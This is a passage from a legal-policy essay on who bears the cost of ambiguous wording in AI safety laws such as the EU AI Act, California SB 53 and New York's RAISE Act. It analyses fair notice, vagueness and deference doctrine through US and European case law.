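# Who should bear the burden of unclear rules in AI safety compliance

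## What does it mean to bear the burden of an unclear rule?

AI safety laws require companies that build powerful AI models to assess and limit the severe harms those models could cause, and to report their findings. The European Union and several US states adopted the first such laws between 2024 and 2026. The technology was changing as legislators wrote them, and much of the wording has no settled meaning yet. A company that builds models (a "developer" in US statutes and a "provider" in EU law) may interpret a duty differently from the regulator.

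The party that loses if a rule's meaning stays unclear bears the *interpretive burden*. A company may pay for precautions the law never required, or skip precautions and be fined. A regulator may bring a case and find that its reading of the rule does not hold. People outside the dispute may go without a protection that legislators meant them to have. Legislators seldom assign this burden openly. It tends to depend on legal doctrine, how a statute divides duties, and who can more easily wait for an answer.

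### The laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and its duties start in stages. The duties that matter most for safety apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission, the EU's executive, has enforced them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act also sets duties for AI systems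 in high-risk uses, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 to give companies and regulators more time to prepare, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the training threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

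New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it along the lines of California's law, and Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), one large difference from California is that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

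Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the duty to publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028. From that date, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

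### Doubt about the rule and doubt about the world

*Regulatory ambiguity* is doubt about what a legal rule requires. A rule may have two distinct readings, or it may use a term with no sharp boundary. SB 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass death or injury. If an attacker took some steps of a plan from a model and the rest from textbooks, investigators could know exactly what the attacker did and still disagree on whether the model's contribution was material, because they interpret the word differently.

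*Factual uncertainty* is doubt about the world, which a legislature cannot remove by redrafting a rule. The same definition covers models that give "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon. Even if everybody agreed on what that phrase means, testers might still not know whether a particular model can give such help, since a model that fails a test may succeed with better prompting or a more skilled user.

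The law needs a rule for deciding cases under each kind of doubt, and the two rules can favor different parties. The party with the *burden of proof* loses if the facts stay unproven. SB 53 expressly assigns this burden in one place, for lawsuits over retaliation. The employee must first show that reporting a danger contributed to, say, a dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If the evidence on that point is evenly balanced, the developer loses.

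The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives courts only limited guidance on unclear meaning, requiring them to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". That seems to favour coverage in close cases, which would put some of the interpretive burden on companies. But the legislature's aims also include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so a company can also appeal to the act's purposes.

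An argument about who should prove the facts does not automatically carry over to who should bear the burden of an unclear rule. A developer holds the test results and the model itself, which is a decent reason to make it prove facts about the model. But it has no such advantage in knowing what a legislator meant by "materially". Someone can consistently think that developers should have to prove their models safe and that the state should lose when its own drafting is unclear.

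### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles the answer in advance, so applying it mostly means checking a fact, such as whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations. A standard names a quality, such as reasonableness, and leaves someone to judge later whether a company's conduct has it. SB 243, another California law, requires chatbot developers to take "reasonable measures" to stop their products from producing sexually explicit material in conversations with minors. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, expects courts to judge what is reasonable largely by what the industry already does. If most companies filter inputs and outputs, a judge will be reluctant to require more, and companies that know this have less reason to do more.

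*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why legislators choose open wording. One is political, since people who disagree can vote for the same text if each can read a preferred meaning into it. The other is that nobody can list in advance all the situations a law will apply to, and open wording lets it adapt. But open wording also takes more effort to interpret and is harder to enforce, and agencies or courts have to narrow it later.

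A numerical threshold avoids much of this but has other weaknesses. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, says a legal definition should, among other things, be precise, adapt to technical progress, and cover all the cases that need regulation and no others. A compute threshold is precise, but it can do badly on the other criteria because the number of operations is only a proxy for capability, which is what legislators care about. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". As Curl points out, the student can rival the teacher after far less computing, so a threshold that counted only the student's own operations would miss a highly capable model. A standard such as "models at the frontier" would cover it, but few developers could tell beforehand whether the standard applied to them.

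The California Legislature fixed the number but told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The Department must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Even so, the number leaves open whose operations count, whatever its size.

### Who is a frontier developer? Airbnb and Qwen

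Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba publishes the models' *weights*, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and alter the models. Curl asks what would follow if Airbnb *fine-tuned* Qwen for customer service, that is, trained it further on Airbnb's own data.

Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used, but suppose for illustration that one Qwen model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and that Airbnb added 10^22 by fine-tuning it, less than a ten-thousandth of that. SB 53 counts "computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning" together. If this means that Alibaba's computing counts toward Airbnb's total, the altered model is a frontier model, Airbnb has trained it, and Airbnb's revenue makes it a *large* frontier developer with the full set of duties. Curl thinks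 the statute seems to support this reading.

The definition of a frontier developer supports a narrower reading, though. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model, but only if that person "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power on it. Airbnb used 10^22 operations, and Alibaba used the rest. If Alibaba's operations counted as Airbnb's, the words about what "the person has used" would seem to add little. A regulator could reply that those words are meant to cover a company partway through a long training run, and that they refer back to the provision that adds the original run to the fine-tuning. The narrow reading looks stronger, but a lawyer could not promise a client that it would prevail.

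New York's legislature copied California's definition, but the Illinois legislature shortened it to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", omitting the phrase about what the person has used. Airbnb's best textual argument is therefore weaker in Illinois, and the same fine-tuning could conceivably bring the company under the law in one state but not another.

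Under the cumulative reading, Airbnb would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from a customer-service assistant. It would face factual as well as legal uncertainty, because Alibaba, a foreign company, has not disclosed how many operations it used in the training run. The state would have the same problem, since it would need to prove that number to win a case. The public would get some documents of doubtful value, and officials would have less time for the companies at the frontier.

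The narrow reading relieves Airbnb and hurts only the companies that paid for compliance out of caution. But it could also let other companies deploy models at or near the frontier with little oversight by fine-tuning open-weight ones. Curl's examples are Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which build applications. The public would then learn less about those models, though the loss is smaller for companies under the revenue line, which owe only a shorter report and incident reports under any reading and are not subject to SB 53's penalties. It is also unclear whether the original developer would fill the gap. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* raises the question of whether that developer must update its own report after a stranger modifies its model, possibly without its knowledge.

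Legislators can write a clearer rule. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold for fine-tuners of 3 × 10^25 operations spent on altering a covered model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the EU, a draft of the Commission's guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, called the matter "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". Under the final guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other models, according to Freshfields. Airbnb's hypothetical 10^22 falls below all of these numbers, and Airbnb could check that against its own records. However, the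 Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Curl proposes a compromise for California that would count computing power cumulatively but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business. He concedes that "substantial" would also be ambiguous. He looks to the Department of Technology to make the change, but it cannot do so alone. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department, according to a second California State Assembly analysis. Only an amendment or a court ruling can now settle the point.

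### Three moments at which the burden falls

Until then, the loss can occur before a model's release, at enforcement or after harm, and the same unclear wording may hurt a different party at each stage.

Before release, no judge settles what an unclear rule requires, so the company acts on its own reading. A cautious company pays for the framework and the reports, delays the product, or drops it. A bolder one releases without the framework or reports, leaving its users and everyone else exposed to whatever risk the duty would have reduced. The choice depends heavily on what the company expects from a court. A company that thinks regulators lose close cases will tend to pick the convenient reading, while one that fears a fine may comply with duties it does not have.

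When the state tries to enforce an unclear rule, either the state or the company can bear the burden. If the court adopts the state's reading, the company pays a penalty, which under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, perhaps for acting on an interpretation it held in good faith. If the court adopts the company's reading, or finds the text too unclear to punish anyone under it, the state has spent money on a failed case and other companies have learned the law's limits. The state can also lose without going to court, if its lawyers decide not to sue because of the wording.

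After harm occurs, the burden of an unclear rule can fall on the injured person, who took no part in the dispute. The legislatures of New York and Illinois both stated that their acts create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue over a breach of the act itself. Penalties do not go to that person either; Illinois pays them into a state fund. The victim has to rely on other law, such as negligence, and may want to argue that the company skipped an assessment it was legally required to make. That argument is weaker if the statute leaves it unclear whether the company was bound at all. If the claim fails, the victim is left with the cost of the injury.

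## When does the law make the regulator lose?

Suppose California fined Airbnb for fine-tuning Qwen without publishing a safety framework. Airbnb could argue that the state had misread the definition of a frontier developer. It could also argue that even if the state was right, nobody could have worked that out in advance, so the fine would be unlawful. A company that wins on the second argument pays nothing, although it broke the rule as the court now understands it.

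US law bases this defense on *fair notice*, the principle that the state may not punish people under a rule whose meaning they could not have worked out beforehand. It comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and courts apply it most often in criminal cases. The leading decision applying it against a regulator concerned cleaning solvent.

### General Electric's solvent

General Electric (GE) scrapped old electrical transformers at a workshop in Chamblee, Georgia. The fluid inside them was rich in PCBs, toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Under the rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), GE had to drain and burn the fluid, rinse the transformer with a solvent, and burn the dirty solvent too. Until March 1987, GE soaked each transformer in freon for 18 hours and burned the freon at once. Then it began distilling the dirty freon. About 90% boiled off and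 condensed into nearly pure freon, which GE used on the next transformers. It immediately burned the remaining 10%, which held almost all the PCBs.

EPA charged GE with breaking the disposal rules. It read them as requiring all the dirty solvent to go straight to the incinerator, which made distillation an unauthorized form of disposal. GE pointed to a section that let companies process PCBs "for purposes of disposal". Nobody disputed what GE had done, so the case depended entirely on what the rule meant, and evidence that GE's method was cleaner than the prescribed one could not settle that. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, found that distillation had reduced the amount of contaminated material but still fined the company $25,000. The agency's appeals board upheld the fine for different reasons.

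GE took the case to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the judges first accepted EPA's reading as permissible because the regulations defined disposal broadly enough to include "decontaminating" PCBs, though they granted that GE's reading might also be reasonable. At the time, courts gave agencies strong deference, accepting their reasonable readings of unclear text, a practice the Supreme Court has since curtailed. If EPA had only ordered GE to stop distilling, the case would have ended there.

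But EPA had also imposed a fine, and the court applied a stricter test to the fine. A company has fair notice if a good-faith reading of the regulations and the agency's other public statements would let it identify with "ascertainable certainty" the standard the agency expects it to meet. It also has notice if the agency told the company what the standard was before the violation.

The judges began with the text. Few people would describe distilling a chemical as disposing of it, and the section on processing seemed to permit what GE did. On EPA's reading, that section would have done nothing except lull companies into thinking they were safe.

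EPA's other statements did not help its case. A 1983 policy statement allowed companies to separate PCBs from liquids without approval if they went on treating the liquids as though still contaminated, which GE did. In April 1987 EPA wrote to GE that distillation might require a permit and asked for more information. It did not tell GE that a permit was definitely required until 1 October, when GE had already stopped distilling.

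The agency had also contradicted itself. In 1984 its office for the region that includes Georgia told another company that it could distill PCB materials without further authorization. EPA at first blamed GE for not seeking a permit, but its appeals board then concluded that the permit provisions were irrelevant. The original complaint, the board's decision and EPA's brief to the court all relied on the wrong subsection, one written for much less contaminated liquids, and GE's own lawyers noticed the mistake only in their last brief. In December 1994, with the case still pending, EPA proposed a rule to "clarify" the disputed section, and the judges took that as a further sign that the old text was unclear.

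The court set aside the fine and the finding of liability, and it barred EPA from using the episode against GE in later proceedings. But EPA kept its interpretation of the rule and could enforce it from then on. EPA therefore bore the burden of the unclear rule for GE's past conduct, and GE bore it for anything it did later.

### How much warning is enough?

The D.C. Circuit had been moving toward this result for some years. In *Gates & Fox* (1986), workplace safety officials cited a tunnelling company for not keeping emergency breathing equipment in an area far from the "advancing face" of the tunnel. Antonin Scalia, then a judge on that court, wrote that a reader could reasonably take the rule to cover only areas near the face. In *Satellite Broadcasting* (1987), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) threw out a license application because the company filed it in Washington rather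 than in Gettysburg, though the rules did not specify where to file. The court set the dismissal aside. An agency may not punish a company for reading the agency's rules reasonably, and losing the chance of a license is a punishment even without a fine.

In *Rollins* (1991), the court upheld a violation but cancelled the $25,000 fine. Rollins Environmental Services had used a solvent to rinse concrete basins that once held PCBs. The rule let companies reuse the solvent "until it contains 50 ppm PCB" and then required them to dispose of it as a PCB. Rollins's solvent never reached that concentration, so the company disposed of it in an unapproved way. The judges accepted EPA's stricter reading but thought Rollins's equally reasonable, and noted that EPA's own offices disagreed. They let the violation stand because Rollins had not properly raised the fair-notice argument, and cancelled the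 fine under a provision that told EPA to consider culpability when it set penalties. Judge Harry Edwards would have set aside the violation too, since it could increase the company's fines in a later case. SB 53 ties its penalty to the severity of the violation, which may give a California court some room for the same compromise.

Howmet Corporation, by contrast, lost to EPA. It makes metal castings for aircraft engines and gas turbines, and it cleaned them with liquid potassium hydroxide until the liquid was too dirty to work. In 1999 and 2000 it sent some of the used liquid to a fertilizer maker, which added it to its product as a source of potassium. EPA treated the liquid as hazardous waste because its rules covered any "spent material", meaning one too contaminated to serve "the purpose for which it was produced". Howmet argued that the liquid was still serving such a purpose, since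 manufacturers sell potassium hydroxide for several uses, including fertilizer. EPA took the phrase to mean the buyer's first use, which was cleaning, and fined Howmet $309,091.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Howmet Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010), the facts were again undisputed, and the majority again found the text ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable. But this time the court upheld the fine, because EPA had published a guidance manual in 1986, thirteen years before the shipments, and announced it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the manual, a contaminated material escaped the rules only if its next use was similar to its first one. The manual gave the example of a used plating bath, which became a spent material if a company used it for anything other than plating. Howmet had to reason by analogy from plating baths to cleaning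 fluid, and the majority thought it should have been able to. "Ascertainable certainty" is evidently less strict than it sounds, since a company may be expected to work out the agency's reading by analogy.

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He thought that a material's purpose in production could not depend on what a buyer later did with it. Quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, he said EPA was rewriting its regulation "under the guise of interpreting" it. His objection applies to guidance in general. An agency can issue a manual much more easily than it can amend a regulation, and once the manual exists, the burden of an unclear text shifts to the companies. This helps a regulator keep up with a changing technology, but it also lets the regulator choose the law's meaning with less scrutiny.

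The Supreme Court took up the same principle twice in June 2012. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, two drug company representatives sued for overtime pay. The law exempted "outside salesmen", and the industry had long treated its representatives, who visit doctors and encourage them to prescribe, as exempt. The Department of Labor did not challenge this until 2009, when it began arguing in court briefs that the representatives did not make sales in the legal sense. The majority refused to defer to the department because doing so would have exposed companies to massive liability for conduct long before the department announced its view. It then interpreted the law itself and ruled for SmithKline. The decision shows that lack of warning can weaken an agency's reading of the law even in a dispute between private parties, where no regulator is trying to punish the company.

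In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency findings against Fox and ABC. In 2004 the FCC had announced that a single expletive could break its rules, and then applied that standard to programs that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It had also fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million for a few seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama. The government pointed out that it had not fined Fox, but the Court answered that the FCC could count the violation against the network later. To justify ABC's fine, the FCC relied on a statement in a 1960 decision that televised nudity might be indecent. The Court held that one isolated and ambiguous statement could not support a fine of more than a million dollars for speech.

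A published document that works through a similar case, like the manual in Howmet, will usually give enough notice, while an old remark that the agency has not acted on, like the FCC's 1960 statement, will not. Airbnb's reading of California's definition is reasonable, so it would have a good defense unless the state had published its own view before the fine-tuning. But "ascertainable certainty" is the D.C. Circuit's test for federal agencies. A company sued by California or New York would have to rely on the constitutional principle behind that test, and state courts could demand less clarity.

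### Striking down the law itself

GE escaped a fine, but the regulation survived. A company can also try to stop the state from enforcing a law at all, by arguing in court that it is unconstitutionally vague. A law is void if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The second test protects people even when they have a fair idea of what the law means, since a very broad law that everybody breaks lets the police or a prosecutor choose whom to punish.

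Business regulation faces a looser version of this test, which comes from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A village near Chicago required a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and similar items alongside records and novelties, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that businesses can be expected to read the relevant law before they act and can often ask the authorities what it means. The Court also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that punish only knowing violations. The most important factor was whether the law threatened a constitutional right such as free speech, which would make the test stricter.

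For AI developers, some of these considerations favor the regulator and others favor the company. Frontier developers are sophisticated businesses with lawyers, and the laws that govern them carry civil penalties. But the Court described the maximum fine of $500 in Hoffman Estates as almost criminal in character, and SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. Much of what the state AI laws require is also publication, which companies argue is compelled speech. Whether courts treat a transparency duty as business regulation or as a restriction on speech could easily decide a vagueness case before anyone looks closely at the wording.

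### Doubt in favor of the accused

*Lenity* is a rule for interpreting a statute rather than a reason to strike it down. If a criminal law is still ambiguous after a judge has tried the ordinary methods of interpretation, the judge chooses the reading that favors the defendant. Judges disagree about how ambiguous the law must be. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that lenity matters only when a "grievous" ambiguity remains, while Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that any reasonable doubt should be enough.

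The state frontier AI laws rely on civil penalties, so lenity helps developers only if it reaches beyond criminal law. *Bittner v. United States* (2023) exposed disagreement about whether it does. Alexandru Bittner had unintentionally failed to file five annual reports of his foreign bank accounts on time, and the law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The government counted each of the 272 accounts he should have reported and demanded $2.72 million, while Bittner counted the five reports, for a total of $50,000. He won by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch relied on the statute's wording and on official guidance that had given the public a different impression of the law from the one the government argued in court. He also invoked lenity, reasoning that courts should construe laws imposing penalties strictly against the government, but only Justice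 Ketanji Brown Jackson joined that part of his opinion.

A position that won only two votes is not binding. Lenity is better established for statutes with both civil and criminal uses, because a word should mean the same thing in both and the canon applies to the criminal use. That does not help a developer charged under a purely civil law. State courts have their own versions of the canon, but SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally points nearly the opposite way.

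Bittner's case does matter for one practical question, how to count violations. If a developer releases four models under a safety framework that omits something the law requires, the state could allege one violation or four, and the maximum penalty would differ by $3 million. A court that applied lenity to civil penalties would count only one violation.

### Europe expects companies to take legal advice

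Under EU law's general principle of *legal certainty*, rules must be clear and people must be able to foresee how authorities will apply them. A stricter principle, the legality of penalties, governs punishment. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both forbid punishment for conduct that was not an offense at the time. The courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg have inferred that the law must also define offenses clearly enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions.

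Courts can expect people to get legal advice about unclear rules. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that French law reserved for pharmacists, such as aspirin and vitamin C. The definition of a medicinal product was unclear in borderline cases, but the court held that the manager could have learned from a lawyer that he ran a real risk of prosecution. It thought this especially reasonable to expect of people who practice a trade, since they are used to proceeding cautiously.

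The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this reasoning to company fines in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). AC-Treuhand was a Swiss consultancy that organized meetings and collected sales data for makers of plastic additives who were fixing prices. It did not make or sell the additives. EU competition law prohibits anticompetitive "agreements between undertakings", and the firm argued that nobody could have foreseen that these words covered a consultant not active in the market. At the time of the conduct, the EU courts had not ruled on a case like it. The Court of Justice still upheld two fines of €174,000 each. It held that judges may clarify an offense gradually if the result is reasonably foreseeable, and that AC-Treuhand should have expected this one, if necessary after taking legal advice.

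The novelty of a regulator's approach can still reduce a fine in Europe. When the Commission first pursued AC-Treuhand over a different cartel, in 2003, it imposed a symbolic fine of €1,000 because its approach to consultancies was fairly new.

The *Cantoni* test is considerably easier for a regulator to meet than the American one. In GE's case the question was whether a careful reader could have identified the agency's reading, whereas in *Cantoni* it was whether a lawyer would have warned of a risk, which a competent lawyer will do wherever the text is open to two readings. A company in Airbnb's position could expect to win on notice in the D.C. Circuit but might well lose in Luxembourg, where a professional who acts in a doubtful area bears most of the burden of interpreting the law. Commission fines under the AI Act will probably be judged by the same test, which is fairly forgiving to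 the regulator.

### Vagueness suits against AI laws

Developers have begun to test AI statutes in court. The most advanced case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted material. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short summary of its training data the next day. It argued mainly that the law would expose its trade secrets and compel it to speak, but also that the text was too vague.

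In its motion, xAI (2026) complained that the legislature had not defined "dataset" or "data point", so a developer could not tell whether to list every website it had drawn on or only broad categories such as public internet data. The law also calls for an account of how the datasets serve the model's "intended purpose", which might mean a single sentence or the company's internal strategy. The summary must cover twelve listed topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer could address all twelve and still fall short. The company wrote that it could not know whether its summaries should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

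Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, he found the record too thin to support the vagueness claim. He noted that, under existing precedent, a list is not vague merely because it is not exhaustive. He accepted that there might be real doubt about whether the law covers systems a developer licenses from others, but xAI had not alleged that it used any. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, quotes his remark that xAI "seems to understand and use with ease" the undefined term "dataset" in its own complaint.

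A developer can use the word "dataset" fluently and still not know whether the state expects it to list ten datasets or ten thousand. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute does not specify how detailed the summary must be and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and that OpenAI's was especially general. If the state accepts those summaries, xAI can copy their level of detail. If the state rejects them, it will have to explain why, and the first company it sues will have a fair-notice defense much like GE's.

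The March ruling does not take that defense away. On vagueness, Bernal decided only that xAI was unlikely, on the evidence so far, to show that the law was void. He also held that xAI could sue because it had published so little and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. So a company can understand a law well enough to risk prosecution under it and still have a decent claim that the state never told it how much to publish. xAI has appealed. Briefs from outside organizations were due by 22 July 2026, with an opinion expected later in the year, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the advocacy group CAIDP.

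xAI's second suit ended, for practical purposes, without a ruling on vagueness. In April 2026 the company sued Colorado over its AI Act of 2024, which required companies to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. As The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, xAI's lawyers argued that the law left key terms undefined and invited arbitrary enforcement. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) gives "historical discrimination" as one of the terms they attacked. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Later that month the company, the department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed and shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block it, according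 to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

The legislators then replaced the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new statute, which the governor signed on 14 May, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The suit was one of several pressures on Colorado, so the vagueness argument should not be credited with the repeal. The phrase "materially influence" may also be no clearer than what it replaced.

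The vagueness argument has been more successful against a related kind of law. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act regulates websites and apps that children are likely to use, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept two parts of the Act on hold because they did not clearly define the conduct they forbid. One restricts how companies use children's data, and the other restricts *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Both forbid, among other things, conduct that a business has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being.

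The same judges let two other provisions go ahead, including the definition of which businesses the law covers, which rests on six listed indicators. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had challenged that definition on free-speech grounds, but the court found that NetChoice had not gathered the evidence to show how the law would apply across the industry. Anyone who asks a court to strike down a law before the state has enforced it must prove such points, so these suits are hard to win even when the law is poorly worded.

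The cases over AB 2013 and the children's law are only two, and both are at an early stage, but they suggest that a duty to publish information on listed topics is easier to defend in court than a duty to avoid harming something as hard to measure as a child's well-being. SB 53 has some of each. It requires developers to publish a framework and lists what the framework must contain. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the vague word "materially", but the harm it covers is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion. Because officials can count that harm, a court might well uphold the definition, and a developer accused in a borderline case would do better to argue that it lacked notice than to attack the definition.

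### Do these doctrines reward companies for not asking?

People defend these doctrines first on grounds of liberty. Someone who cannot tell what a law prohibits must either risk punishment or avoid conduct that may be legal. For a developer, that could mean withholding a useful model. The argument is strongest for individuals and small firms, and somewhat weaker for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that can afford extensive legal advice. That is roughly why the Supreme Court relaxed the vagueness test for businesses in *Hoffman Estates*, and European courts go further.

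The argument from even-handed enforcement applies to companies of any size. EPA's Southeast office told one firm in 1984 that it could distill PCBs, and a few years later the agency prosecuted GE for doing so. Under AB 2013, an attorney general with no published standard could sue one developer over a summary at least as detailed as its competitors'. The public also has an interest in preventing this, because a regulator who can choose targets freely can also spare companies it favors.

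Defenders also expect regulators who lose cases to write better rules, just as reading unclear contracts against their drafters encourages careful drafting. GE's case offers some support, since EPA proposed a clearer rule during the dispute. But the judges then used that proposal as evidence against the agency, which gives agencies a reason not to clarify a rule while they are litigating it. EPA had also written the regulation it was enforcing, whereas California's Attorney General would be enforcing words that the legislature chose. Legislators who picked vague wording so that opponents could vote for the same text may not mind much if he loses. The pressure should work better in New York, where the Department of Financial Services can both make rules under the RAISE Act and be embarrassed by losing under them.

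The main objection to these doctrines is that they reward ignorance. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, a company has notice if the agency told it what to do before the violation. So a company that asks and receives an unwelcome answer loses its defense, while a competitor that never asked keeps it. A developer's lawyer might reasonably advise against asking the regulator about an unclear definition.

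The courts have partly closed this gap. The test covers notice that a company "should have received", so Howmet could not use its failure to read EPA's manual as a defense. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court counted it against the business that it could have asked the authorities for clarification. Contact with the agency also did not hurt GE. The company had sought a permit for a related process in 1986, and when EPA wrote to it in April 1987, its general counsel replied by explaining how GE read the rules. The judges treated that reply as evidence that GE had honestly misunderstood the agency.

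GE benefited from the exchange because EPA's letter was so noncommittal. A company benefits from not asking when the regulator has a clear view, has not published it, and would disclose it if asked. That is a good reason for regulators to publish the answers they give individual companies, so that every developer has notice whether it asked or not. It is a weaker reason to abandon fair notice, because without the defense a company that asked and got no answer could face the same fine as one that never asked.

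Even with better publication, the defense protects a company for what it did before it had notice, and other people bear the risk from that conduct. In GE's case the risk was slight, because the company had stopped distilling by October 1987, within about seven months of starting, and the process had left less contaminated waste than the approved one. A developer that misread an AI safety law for as long could release a model without the required assessment. Fair notice would bar the fine, though a regulator with power to order compliance could still demand the assessment as soon as it announced its reading.

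## When does the law make the company lose?

General Electric did not have to pay its fine, but it had to follow EPA's reading of the disposal rule from then on, because the court deferred to that reading without deciding whether it was the best one. When a court defers, a company that disagrees with the agency loses unless it can show that the agency's reading is unreasonable. US courts apply separate tests to regulations, which agencies write, and to statutes, which Congress writes.

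### Asking the author of the rule

Courts' deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations is now called *Auer* deference, after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a dispute about overtime for senior police officers. Under Labor Department regulations, officers on a true salary could not claim overtime, but a salary did not count if it was "subject to" reductions for poor performance. The officers' manual warned that they might lose pay for disciplinary offenses. Four appeals courts had held that such a warning entitled employees to overtime, while two had required a realistic chance of losing pay. The Supreme Court asked the Labor Department, which preferred the stricter test, and accepted its answer because it was not "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation", a standard from 1945. The officers lost because deference helps whichever side the agency takes, which here was the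 employer's.

The *Auer* doctrine survived by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, was refused disability benefits in the 1980s, won them in 2006, and wanted them backdated. That depended on whether two service records were "relevant". The Department of Veterans Affairs thought they were not, because they showed he had been in combat, which nobody disputed, and did not bear on the diagnosis, which was why his first claim had failed. An appeals court found both readings of the word reasonable and deferred to the department. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had been too quick to decide that the rule was ambiguous.

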